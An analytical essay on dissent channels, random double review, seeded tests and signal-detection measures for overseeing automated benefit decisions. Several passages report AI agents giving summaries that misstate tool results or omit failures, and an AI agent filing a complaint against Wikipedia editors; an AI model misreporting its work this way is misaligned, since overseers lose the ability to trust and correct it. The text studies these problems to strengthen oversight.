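The benefits agency could require consent from its union and an outside ombudsman before it shortens a deadline, restricts who may dissent, abolishes an appeal or cuts the channel's budget. It could still add staff or extend protection without their consent. The main drawback is that the agency would be slower to change a plainly bad rule. The union might also trade its consent for something else, which is a reason to require the ombudsman's as well.

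Those who consent to the change need to see what staff think of it. While the NRC's staff were preparing changes to how the agency screens problems found in inspections, someone filed a non-concurrence about the screening. The paper sent to the commissioners mentions it, but the agency did not publish the objection or its response, so outsiders cannot judge whether the response was good. An ombudsman should receive such objections in full, with names removed if necessary.

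Requiring outside consent might have forced the agency to publish more than two pilots before the March 2026 revision. It would not necessarily have stopped the revision, because Congress wanted dissents to cause less delay.

### Does insulation protect waste?

A manager could object that all this makes a slow process permanent. Regulators do waste effort on trivial matters. According to Longstreth and colleagues, the NRC's own inspector general criticised the agency in 1997 for enforcing every rule so strictly that attention went to areas that mattered little for safety. Lutz and Cole report that some people who file a differing professional opinion only want the agency to record their view, and a long investigation does little for them.

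Delays also hurt the people a channel exists to help, because a faulty system may keep making the same mistake until the panel reports. A dissenter who waits most of a year for an answer may conclude that nobody is interested. Institutions should therefore shield the examination of a dissent from pressure for efficiency, but allow cuts to the waiting time around it.

Some efficiency measures are harmless because they don't change the evidence, the reviewers or the right to dissent. Software can fetch the payslip and the system's log so nobody has to search for them. Reviewers can work full time on a case. A dissenter who only wants her view on record can say so in writing and skip the panel, provided she can change her mind. The agency can publish its answer to a common question so staff don't have to ask it again.

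Savings are suspect if they come from looking at fewer documents, hearing from fewer people or letting fewer dissents in. A time limit can have any of these effects without explicitly requiring them. Twenty-one business days would probably be enough for the arrears dispute if the agency already had a copy of the system to test. The technical member could run her tests in the first week, and reading 150 files at 20 minutes each would take 50 hours. But if the supplier first had to provide an old version of the software, or a lawyer had to settle what the benefit rules mean, the panel would run out of time and might report that it had found no fault. The panel should be able to extend the deadline by giving reasons to the head of the channel, and a hold should continue during the extension.

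An agency can also test a faster process on disputes it has already settled. It gives the old files to new reviewers, hides the original outcomes, and imposes the new time limit. Someone then has to read both sets of reasons in every case where the conclusions differ, because sometimes the original panel will have been wrong.

The number of cases matters a great deal. If a process has no failures in n trials, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

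1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a process has no failures in two trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 78%. So even if both of the NRC's pilots had reached the right answer, the process could still go wrong most of the time. Ten trials without a failure would lower the limit to 26%, and about 60 would bring it below 5%. At ten new cases a year, the agency would wait six years for that many, but it already has the files of 63 differing professional opinions.

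## Channels for decisions that no employee reviews

Suppose the invented agency saves money by no longer having a caseworker open each file before the decision goes out. The system decides all 100,000 applications and sends the letters overnight, and the agency keeps only ten of its 50 caseworkers. No caseworker sees the cleaner's refusal before it is sent, so none can override it, and all 5,000 of the system's wrong recommendations become decisions.

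A dissent channel can still work when no employee reviews the decisions, but the agency has to show decisions to people who can object. It can give staff random samples of decisions, send complaints to people with authority over the system, and consult the employees who deal with the consequences. The agency also needs the power to suspend the system and enough skilled staff to take over its work.

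### Random samples

Each week the agency could pick finished cases at random and have caseworkers decide them again from the documents, without seeing what the system decided. A caseworker who reaches a different result records her reason as a case-level dissent. Someone with authority over the case then checks it and corrects the decision if the caseworker is right.

Deciding a case without the system takes about 80 minutes. Only one decision in 250 contains the arrears error, and the cleaner's caseworker needed to see three files with the error before she suspected a pattern. The table shows how likely a random sample is to contain at least three of these files, assuming that caseworkers recognise every one.

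| Cases sampled in a year | Hours of work | Arrears errors expected | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 667 | 2 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1,333 | 4 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 2,667 | 8 | 99% |

If ten caseworkers split a sample of 1,000 files, the four arrears files will mostly go to different people, so the caseworkers need a shared list of their reasons or a regular meeting to compare them.

A targeted sample takes far fewer hours. If the agency took 60 cases from the 1,200 in which one month's income was unusually high, it would find about 20 arrears errors in 80 hours. But someone would first have to suspect that kind of case, so part of the sample should stay random. Even a good sample leaves most victims waiting, because a sample of 1,000 misses 99% of the wrong decisions.

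### Complaints that reach someone with authority

Wikipedia's editors gained some control over ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from articles without a person reviewing its edits first. In 2010 it sometimes removed honest edits too. University of Colorado Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* summarises a study of the public debates about whether to approve the program. Editors could not change it, but they could complain to the committee that decided what bots were allowed to do. The committee then went to the developers, who refined the program's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

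The bot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism at the time. Error rates later fell, according to the summary, but it gives no before-and-after figures, so it is unclear how large the improvement was or how much of it the developers would have made without the complaints.

A single complaint can lead to a general fix. On Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* page (2010), a user asked about an edit that the bot had wrongly treated as vandalism. A developer replied that the bot had probably failed to recognise colour codes, and that a component still under development would fix this. The fix would help everyone who used such codes.

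In the same discussion, an editor whose edit the bot had wrongly removed complained that its warning was harsh and did not make clear that users could undo the removal. The editor also worried that trying again would make the bot more likely to flag their edits. A refusal letter from the benefits agency should therefore explain how to contest the decision and promise that a complaint will not count against later applications.

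Many people will leave without complaining. A German project on algorithms and society, reframe[Tech], describes how Wikipedia has turned away potentially valuable authors, some perhaps for good. The German-language Wikipedia does not let programs delete contributions on their own, but it has also struggled to keep editors. Having a person make the deletion evidently does not solve the problem if newcomers are still rejected without explanation.

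If one in ten of the 400 people wrongly refused over arrears complains, the hypothetical agency will receive 40 complaints a year. A clerk who can only explain decisions will close all 40. If the clerk can instead send them to the duty specialist, the third complaint could trigger the same two-day check that a caseworker's dissent would have triggered. The agency should match each complaint to a real case, partly because software can now file complaints too. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an AI agent that filed a conduct complaint against human editors on Wikipedia.

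Visible human help may also encourage people to complain. Li and Bitterly surveyed 400 food-delivery riders in two Chinese cities. An algorithm alone managed half of them. The others also had human managers who adjusted unfair assignments and helped them challenge automatic penalties. Riders were more likely to trust this joint arrangement when they could see the managers step in. The survey measured trust, not how many wrong penalties the managers reversed.

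### Staff who answer for decisions they cannot change

In 2017 a large German bank handed its loan decisions to an AI tool. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) draws on about 31 days of observation there and conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers, between January 2019 and January 2025. Consultants entered a customer's details and clicked "make a decision". They could not change the result, but they had to explain it to the customer.

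For each refusal, the tool produced a page of reasons that often baffled consultants. One asked how a person with an above-average income and no debts could be refused a loan because of an "unstable financial situation". Such questions could have started a system-level dissent, but consultants hid the page and made up reasons, such as a new income threshold or a bad credit history. When one customer objected that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that his credit history must contain a bad entry he didn't know about.

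The consultants were protecting their jobs, because they feared customers would see no need for someone who only typed in data. But customers who hear a false reason cannot contest the real one, and nobody who could examine the tool hears the objections that consultants keep to themselves. Customers did little to expose the problem because they rarely applied for loans, assumed the consultant knew best, and could try another bank.

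A bank in this position could add a button marked "I cannot explain this decision". Pressing it would leave the refusal in place but send the file to someone who could investigate. If 50 consultants pressed it for refusals based on an "unstable financial situation", the bank would have good reason to check what that phrase covered. Meanwhile, the consultant could tell the customer that she did not understand the reason either and had asked for an explanation. That would be embarrassing, but less harmful than sending a customer to search for a debt that does not exist.

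Mayer and her co-authors also studied seed sorters at a plant-breeding company, who could not overturn the AI's decisions because the machine sorted the seeds immediately. They too began by inventing reasons, usually the seeds' colour. But they dealt repeatedly with the same supply-chain managers, who complained that "colour" did not help them decide where to send a batch. The sorters studied the machine's images until they could give better answers, and the two groups began to meet every week. At the benefits agency, telephone clerks mostly talk to strangers, as the bank's consultants did. But welfare advisers see many refused applicants and will keep coming back, so a monthly meeting with them could also lead to better explanations.

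Front-line workers' doubts can also be mistaken. One seed sorter sometimes disagreed with the machine, then heard from buyers that the seed was good. His doubts were still worth reporting, because the buyers' answer resolved the disagreement and he learned from it.

Staff also need to see the evidence in a case. In a third company in the study, recruiters lost access to applicants' CVs and letters once an AI tool had taken over the first selection. They received personality scores and graphs instead, and later spent four months helping developers make these more convincing to senior managers. Someone who sees only the system's output has little basis for disputing it. The agency's telephone clerks should therefore be able to open the cleaner's payslip, even though they no longer decide her case.

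### When the system takes many steps

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, many of which it chooses itself. Suppose the invented agency buys one that writes to the cleaner's employer, reads the reply, works out her income and issues the refusal. The employer might correctly confirm that it paid her 6,000 in March, and the agent then report "income verified". A reviewer who reads only that summary has no reason to suspect an error.

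*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews why people find AI agents hard to oversee. Agents produce plans, messages and results faster than anyone can read them, and the record may be scattered across several components. If an agent repeatedly asks for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve. An agent's own account of its work may also misstate what another program returned or leave out a failure.

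The paper's remedies include limiting what an agent may do without approval and checking its summaries against the raw log of its actions. To check the summaries, the invented agency would give caseworkers the log and the original documents for every sampled case. If reading the log adds 40 minutes per case, a sample of 1,000 will take 2,000 hours to review instead of 1,333.

Mitchell and her co-authors also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on people's approvals, careless approvals reinforce its mistakes. The risk may be greater when nobody reviews individual cases. Of the 400 people wrongly refused over arrears, 360 never complain, and a supplier that trains the system on unchallenged decisions as if they were correct would include those 360 errors. The agency's contract should allow training only on cases that a person has decided independently.

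#### An agent on the organisation chart

Some companies give an AI agent a name, a job description and a place on the organisation chart. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% worked for organisations that did this. The managers could then take part in an experiment, which gave them 20 minutes to look for errors in up to five job descriptions or budget documents. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but some were told that the drafts came from an AI tool, some that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and others that they came from a human employee called Alex.

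The labels made no detectable difference on average among the 813 managers in the final analysis. An effect appeared only among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. Calling the source an AI employee instead of a tool lowered their accuracy score by about 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. The score combines the share of errors a manager found with the share of flagged items that were errors.

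These managers also asked for an additional review more often, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. They assigned nine points less responsibility to themselves and eight points more to the AI system. They seem to have done less checking themselves and passed it on to somebody else. The "human employee" label did not have the same effect.

The result is fragile because the paper is a preliminary draft and the sample is small. If 23% of the final sample also had AI on their charts, the result rests on fewer than 200 people divided among three labels. Organisations also choose whether to list AI agents, so managers at those that do may differ from other managers in ways the study did not measure. Company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern.

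The precaution takes so little effort that it is worth taking anyway. The invented agency can call its system a system and name a person responsible for its decisions. Wiles and her co-authors suggest pairing each AI agent with such a person. They also want review standards that stop managers from asking for another review instead of doing their own.

### A person told to disagree

If few employees see the decisions, a manager might appoint someone to argue against the system. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that an appointed critic is a poor substitute for someone who sincerely disagrees. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three versions of an assigned one. The sincere dissenter was better at prompting others to find solutions. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that an assigned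 dissenter could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

Asking people to look for problems may work better than telling them to object. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers who were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically made more accurate and fairer decisions. Unlike the consultants at the German bank, these officers could act on their doubts, so the result does not show that encouragement alone would help people who have no power over the decision.

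Every six months, the hypothetical agency could have two caseworkers spend a week making up applicants whom the system might treat wrongly. One might have two jobs, another a month without pay, and a third several months of arrears. If the system refuses the third, the caseworkers have a real disagreement with it, and their finding should go to the same panel as any other system-level dissent.

This also protects the two caseworkers somewhat, because finding faults is their assigned task. The agency should rotate the job, or managers may start to dismiss objections from "the person who always objects". It should also keep the ordinary channel open to everyone else. Otherwise, a manager could tell the telephone clerk that the official critics have already considered the matter.

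### A second model that argues back

A language model can produce objections very cheaply. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested such objections on groups that received an AI's recommendation. In some versions of the experiment, a language model argued against the recommendation, and in others it challenged the majority's opinion. The study found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and this usually did not make the task feel much more demanding.

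This is consistent with Nemeth's work on how dissent affects people's thinking and the solutions they find. An artificial objection may be enough to make a group check one recommendation, even if it does little to make the group more original. But those groups still made the decisions themselves, whereas when the invented agency sends a refusal overnight, there is nobody for an objection to persuade. A model that objected to all 100,000 decisions would also be wrong 19 times out of 20, so staff would soon ignore it.

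The agency could instead have a second model decide every application separately and send those on which the two models disagree to a caseworker. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time and can only award or refuse support. The table compares two models that make independent errors with two that share 60% of their errors.

| Result in a year | Independent errors | 60% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
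| Wrong decisions the second model disputes | 4,750 | 2,000 |
| Correct decisions it disputes | 4,750 | 2,000 |
| Wrong decisions nobody disputes | 250 | 3,000 |

When the systems share errors, disputes fall from 9,500 to 4,000, but the first system is as inaccurate as before and 3,000 wrong decisions now pass without dispute. A manager could mistake the drop in disputes for an improvement.

Both models can make the same errors. If both learned from the agency's past decisions, both may have learned that people with arrears should be refused. The second model may also receive the figure of 6,000 from the first instead of reading the payslip. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* showed that changing the supplier does not guarantee independent errors.

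Models with the same objective can miss the same errors even if their data differ. A model designed to prevent improper payments will flag awards to dispute but not the cleaner's refusal. If two models were built to keep care budgets within a limit, probably neither would flag the cuts in Arkansas. Comparing their outputs would not reveal the nurse's objection that the limit itself was wrong.

The agency can reduce the overlap by giving the second model the original documents and the benefit rules and asking it to look specifically for wrongful refusals. The agency should then compare the model's results with the random sample, because nobody else will examine the cases in which both systems agree.

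### Keeping people who can do the work

ClueBot NG, a bot that undoes bad edits on Wikipedia, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these breakdowns to study what happened without it. Bad edits took almost twice as long to undo, but the rest of Wikipedia's quality control eventually dealt with those it had missed at first. Wikipedia could manage without the bot, though more slowly, because it still had other ways to undo bad edits.

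The invented agency has much less spare capacity. A hold on the 1,200 applications a year with an unusual month of income would take 133 hours of work a month, or one full-time caseworker. Suspending the whole system would take more than 80 caseworkers, and the agency has ten, so it can suspend the system only for a few classes of case.

Those ten also have to stay good at the work. Mitchell and her co-authors cite what Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practice, so they are least prepared when they have to take over, and new employees may never learn the skill.

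Experienced staff may also feel the least welcome. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied loan consultants who could not alter or reject an AI system's decisions. The University of Passau reports that they interviewed 60 of these consultants in 2019. According to the science news service idw, consultants with long experience felt devalued, while those who had recently joined or moved from other departments felt the system strengthened their position. These newcomers could do the job because of the system, and would presumably find it harder to tell when it was wrong.

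Suppose 15% of the agency's ten caseworkers leave each year, and their replacements have never decided a claim by hand. Four or five of the original caseworkers would remain after five years, and two after ten. Keeping ten posts is therefore not enough. Each new caseworker could decide 200 cases without the system, under supervision, before joining the team. At 80 minutes per case, this would take about seven weeks.

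Mitchell and her co-authors recommend that staff regularly do the task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. The random sample provides some of this practice. If ten caseworkers share 1,000 cases a year, each decides about two a week from the documents alone. The paper doesn't test how much practice people need, so it is unclear whether two a week are enough.

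The agency could also reserve some kinds of claim for caseworkers. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers make decisions after seeing an AI's recommendation. The officers added more to profits when decisions relied more on soft information, or knowledge that is hard to reduce to figures, and less when their own interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. Profit is a poor measure for a benefits agency, but the finding suggests reserving claims that depend on an unusual tenancy or a complicated family situation. Caseworkers would still need the random sample to stay familiar with ordinary claims.

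The ten caseworkers have spare time in a normal month. At 30 minutes a case, the sample of 1,000, a year-long hold and 4,000 disputes from the second model would take about 4,900 of their 16,000 hours. Complaints and training would take some of the rest. The agency should still base the minimum number of posts on the cases its staff would have to decide during the largest hold it is prepared to order.

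## Evaluating whether the channel works

Suppose the invented agency kept all 50 caseworkers and opened its dissent channel a year ago. Staff have since submitted six system-level dissents. A board member thinks the low number is good news, because she expects a faulty system to attract more complaints.

Caseworkers might also file few reports because they get most faults fixed by phoning the software team, or because they have all heard about a colleague who lost a promotion after using the channel. At USAID, whose channel received only a handful of messages a year, a former senior official told POGO that employees could easily reach the agency's leaders in other ways. POGO replied that this did not explain why contractors' staff, who had no such access, hardly used the channel either. The benefits agency could make the same comparison. If its telephone clerks know nobody on the software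 team and use the channel as little as the caseworkers do, easy informal correction is probably not the reason for the low number of reports.

Override counts are just as ambiguous, since careless caseworkers can have almost the same override rate as perfect ones. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests checking what happened after each override, including to the person who made it. It quotes Kaan Esendemir, an enterprise architect, who finds that companies usually record the final decision but not always the disagreement.

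The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and Gaube and colleagues judge it by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. To judge the channel this way, the agency has to find out how many recommendations were wrong and what happened to them.

### What to measure

| Measure | Where the figure comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Seeded tests and random double review | Seeded errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
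| False-alarm rate | Recommendations that a double review found correct | Reviewers make mistakes too |
| Time to a reasoned answer | Dates in the channel's log | An average of closed cases omits those still waiting |
| Share of dissents that changed something | Closing records | Managers may already have conceded the best objections informally |
| Later treatment of dissenters | Personnel decisions, read one by one | There are too few dissenters for statistics |
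| Belief that dissent is safe | Anonymous survey of current and departing staff | Frightened people may not reply |

The time to a reasoned answer should be measured until the dissenter receives a reply to her argument, because sending an acknowledgement takes almost no effort. The measure should also include open cases. If the agency has answered four dissents in 20 days each and six others have been waiting for 200 days, the average for closed cases is 20 days, but the median wait across all ten is at least 200.

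Asking dissenters whether the process was quick enough is no substitute for measuring how long it took. According to POGO, 89% of those who answered a 2013 survey at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found the panel's review timely, although most cases overran the 120-day target by at least 80 days. The 89% appears to be eight people, since the NRC's own account describes nine replies, eight of them satisfied with the timing.

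The agency should decide in advance what counts as a change. A corrected program, a clarified rule and a review of past refusals all count. A low success rate can be healthy, so an outsider should also check after two years how many of the rejected dissents have turned out to be right.

A survey that asks whether employees feel safe using the channel should report how many are unsure. The NRC was encouraged that only 15% of its employees would be unwilling to use its differing professional opinion process. But 18% worried that using it could affect their careers and another 46% were unsure, so little more than a third were confident that it would not. The Union of Concerned Scientists instead cites surveys in which only 15% would be willing to use the process. The two organizations may be describing different surveys, or one may have reversed the figure, which is a good reason to publish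 the exact question and every answer.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, an evaluator places known wrong recommendations in the workflow, checks whether staff challenge them, and stops them before they take effect. Airports have for years run similar tests on security screeners, who examine X-ray images of bags and almost never see a bomb. Threat image projection software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether the item was fictional.

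Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these projections, which 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years, and 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Scores from projected threats can therefore show whether detection is rising or falling, but they overestimate how many real items staff would catch.

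The benefits agency could build its test from 200 closed cases whose correct outcome is beyond dispute. The evaluator changes the names and dates, attaches a wrong recommendation and sends the files to caseworkers among their ordinary work. The software blocks any letter or payment these files would trigger. Each caseworker gets about four of them a year. Each file takes 50 minutes, so the test takes 167 hours of caseworker time in total.

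If caseworkers challenge 80 of the 200, the estimated detection rate is 40%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points, so the true rate for errors like these is probably between 33% and 47%.

Managers will want to know which caseworkers did badly, and the test can't tell them. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to luck. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the individual. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, shows what happens when a test is k times as long:

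new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability. If the agency's files separated good caseworkers from bad ones as well as the airport's images did, four files instead of 100 would make k equal to 0.04 and the reliability 0.09. More than nine-tenths of the variation between caseworkers would be luck. Testing each of them with 100 files would take 5,000 seeded errors, as many as the system makes by itself. The agency should therefore score the office and keep individual results away from managers. Staff should know that tests take place, or the first person to discover one will reasonably see it as a trap.

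#### What staff learn from the tests

People can learn to recognise test cases instead of errors. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. In 24% of them, the threat sat at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. In 26%, the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these faults. A screener who learns to look for them will score well on the test but may miss a real threat.

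Familiarity has a similar effect. Buser and colleagues saw scores at their airport rise over the four years, but could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. The benefits agency should use each seeded file only once and make some of the errors hard to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in scientific papers. The first mistakes were so basic that AI models caught them immediately, and making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For caseworkers, the equivalent would be a file missing the second page of a payslip.

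More fundamentally, an evaluator can seed only errors that someone already knows about. No one would have thought to include the arrears problem before the cleaner's caseworker noticed it. A high score therefore shows only that staff catch familiar mistakes, and the agency needs another method for unfamiliar ones.

Seeded tests of people who check automated decisions are still rare. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them for staff who review the work of AI agents at AI companies, and reports that nobody has published such a test. The agency could also use seeded faults to test the rest of its channel. The supplier would secretly plant a fault in a test copy, and an evaluator would have a caseworker submit a system-level dissent about it, then see whether the duty specialist finds the fault.

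### Skill and willingness

A detection rate of 40% could mean that caseworkers fail to notice errors, or that they notice them and keep quiet. Better training might help with the first problem, and protection with the second. Signal detection theory, developed for tasks such as reading radar screens, is one way to separate the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*.

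The theory assumes that each file gives the caseworker some amount of evidence that the recommendation is wrong. This amount varies even when the recommendation is correct, because some legitimate files look odd, and it follows a bell curve. When the recommendation is wrong, the amount follows a second bell curve with the same width but a higher average. The caseworker challenges a recommendation whenever the evidence exceeds her own threshold.

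Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. It measures skill, and at zero she cannot tell wrong recommendations from correct ones at all. The criterion, written c (and unrelated to the cost c in the earlier decision rule), is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to her threshold. A high criterion means that she demands a lot of evidence before she speaks. If H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate,

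d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 40% of the curve lies below −0.25, so z(0.40) is −0.25.

With 40% detection and 3% false alarms, z(0.40) = −0.253 and z(0.03) = −1.881. Sensitivity is −0.253 + 1.881, or 1.63, and the criterion is 2.134 / 2, or 1.07. Suppose the agency then introduces the protections against retaliation, and a year later detection has risen to 60% and false alarms to 7%.

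| | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before protection | 40% | 3% | 1.63 | 1.07 |
| After protection | 60% | 7% | 1.73 | 0.61 |

Caseworkers have become much more willing to object, but they are hardly any better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones. If each year's figures come from 200 seeded errors and 950 recommendations known to be correct, the rise of 0.10 in sensitivity has a margin of error of about 0.32, so it could easily be chance. The fall of 0.46 in the criterion is well outside its margin of 0.16. An agency that looked only at the detection rate might have credited its training course with the improvement.

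The formula can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces a perfect score on n cases with (n − 0.5)/n. An office that catches all of its 20 seeded errors would count as catching 97.5%. The two curves may also have different widths, which a single pair of rates cannot show. Asking caseworkers how confident they were in each decision would help check for this.

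#### How willing staff should be

Making caseworkers more willing to challenge recommendations isn't always better. With protection, they would challenge 3,000 wrong recommendations and 6,650 correct ones a year, or 9,650 in total, about twice as many as before. If a second reviewer upholds 90% of the correct challenges and 20% of the mistaken ones, the net gain in correct decisions rises from 1,230 to 1,370. The agency would need about twice as many reviewers to get those 140 extra decisions right.

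Signal detection theory can also show where the threshold ought to be. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the best criterion as the one that maximises the expected payoff. At the benefits agency, that works out as

best c = ln[(1 − e) × w / (e × u × v)] / d′

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, u and w are the shares of correct and mistaken challenges that the reviewer upholds, and v is how many times worse a missed error is than a spoiled decision. If the two are equally bad, v is 1 and the best criterion after protection is 0.83, so caseworkers at 0.61 are challenging too much. If every challenge concerns a refusal and a wrongful refusal is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment, the best criterion is 0.60, almost exactly where they are. The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time, which would push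 it up.

### Decisions whose outcome nobody sees

Evaluators need to know the right answer before they can count a challenge as correct, and the agency's ordinary records are a poor guide to it. After the agency pays a claim, a later check may show that the person did not qualify, but the agency usually doesn't re-examine claims it has refused.

Suppose that 3,000 of the system's 5,000 errors are wrongful refusals and 2,000 are wrongful awards, and that nobody overrides any of them. Later checks find half of the wrongful awards, and one in ten of the wrongly refused people appeals and wins. The records would then contain 1,000 wrongful awards and 300 wrongful refusals. A manager would conclude that the system is too generous, although it makes three wrongful refusals for every two wrongful awards.

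The records also make dissenters look worse than they are. When a caseworker overturns a refusal and makes an award, a later check may show that she was wrong. A colleague who accepts a wrongful refusal usually runs no such risk, so the agency accumulates evidence against dissenters.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan present a mathematical model of a supervisor in this position. One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to order a biopsy after seeing a machine's recommendation. She learns whether the machine was right, and adjusts her trust in it, only if she orders the biopsy. Under some conditions, she never determines whether the machine is better than she is, and keeps overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it altogether. Under others, she can come to believe wrongly that it is better.

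The doctor in the study's model already makes the best choice she can for each patient, so being more conscientious would not solve the problem. Systematic overruling need not come from distrust of machines, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, a summary of the study by the business school ESMT Berlin. The model has not been matched to the records of any real workplace, but its central assumption fits a benefits office well, and waiting for more experience will not fix the problem.

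#### Random double review

The random samples suggested for a fully automated agency would fill this gap too, provided the new reviewer sees neither the recommendation nor the caseworker's decision.

American unemployment insurance already works this way. According to Department of Labor guidance, states draw weekly random samples of both paid and denied claims, and independent investigators audit them. NELP's *Workers Denied* (2025), a brief from a workers' rights group, notes that states must take part and that the audits aim to find problems affecting the whole system. Investigators verify the facts in each file, obtain missing information and look for new evidence, according to NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023).

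In 2020 these audits found that, nationally, an average of 17.68% of denials based on a claimant's past earnings were improper, compared with 45% in New Mexico. These rates do not separate software errors from other errors, but they show how many errors an agency can miss if it never reviews its denials.

The invented agency could draw a sample of 1,000 from its 100,000 recommendations, and about 50 of those would be wrong. If the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, she will disagree with about 48 of the wrong recommendations and 28 of the correct ones. More than a third of the apparent errors would be her own. A second person deciding those 76 cases independently would catch nearly all of these mistakes, unless both reviewers misread the same rule. The second round would add about 100 hours to the first round's 1,333.

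The agency can then check how many of the 50 wrong recommendations its caseworkers challenged. If they challenged 20, the detection rate is again 40%, but the margin of error is 14 points instead of seven. Matching the precision of the seeded test would take about 4,000 cases and more than 5,300 hours. The smaller sample is still useful because it includes errors nobody has thought of. If staff catch 40% of the seeded errors but only eight of the 50 real ones, they are probably missing a kind of error that the evaluator did not know to seed.

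The 950 correct recommendations in the sample give the false-alarm rate to within about one percentage point. The airport study had no comparable figure because its system did not separate false alarms from bags that screeners rejected for good reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Double review works much less well for bail, where no reviewer can find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have offended.

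### Why statistics rarely prove retaliation

An agency that looks for retaliation by comparing dissenters' appraisals with everyone else's would need years to detect even a severe effect, such as a drop in the share of dissenters who receive the top rating from a normal 30% to 15%.

If 15 people dissent in a year and none face retaliation, four or five of them should get the top rating. Even then, two or fewer would get it about one year in eight, so a year with only two is weak evidence of retaliation.

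Statisticians usually plan a study to have 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.30, p₂ is 0.15 and p is their average, 0.225. The answer is 121 dissenters and 121 colleagues. At 15 dissenters a year, that takes eight years. Using all 35 of the other caseworkers as the comparison group would shorten it to about six, but many of the same people would appear every year, which makes the data less informative than the formula assumes. By then the manager responsible may have retired.

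Even a clear difference would need interpretation. Dissenters may already have been unusually good caseworkers, in which case merely average ratings would hide a penalty. They may also have been on worse terms with their managers before they used the channel.

Somebody therefore has to review each later personnel decision about a dissenter individually, and the evaluator should check that this review works. She could take the appraisals of the 15 dissenters and 15 comparable colleagues, remove the names and ratings, and ask an outside manager to rate the work. If the outsider rates a dissenter's work much higher than the dissenter's own manager did, that manager should have to explain the gap. This cannot prove a motive, but it can show within a year which ratings look hard to justify.

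Agencies could also pool their figures. Ten agencies of this size would together have 150 dissenters in a single year, enough for the comparison. They would first have to record whether each retaliation complaint concerns the dissent channel. According to POGO, the State Department's inspector general does not track this for the department's Dissent Channel, so nobody can readily count how often its users have faced retaliation.

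### Introducing the channel office by office

The simplest way to judge the channel's effect is to measure the detection rate before it opens and again a year later, though other changes during that year could also affect the rate. For example, the supplier may update the software, or a newspaper report on a wrongful refusal may make everyone more alert.

Suppose the agency's caseworkers sit in five offices of ten people each, and the channel opens in one office every three months, in random order. The offices still waiting show what would have happened without the channel. If detection rises from 40% to 60% in the offices with the channel and from 40% to 50% in the others, the channel's estimated effect is 10 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of only the offices with the channel would put it at 20.

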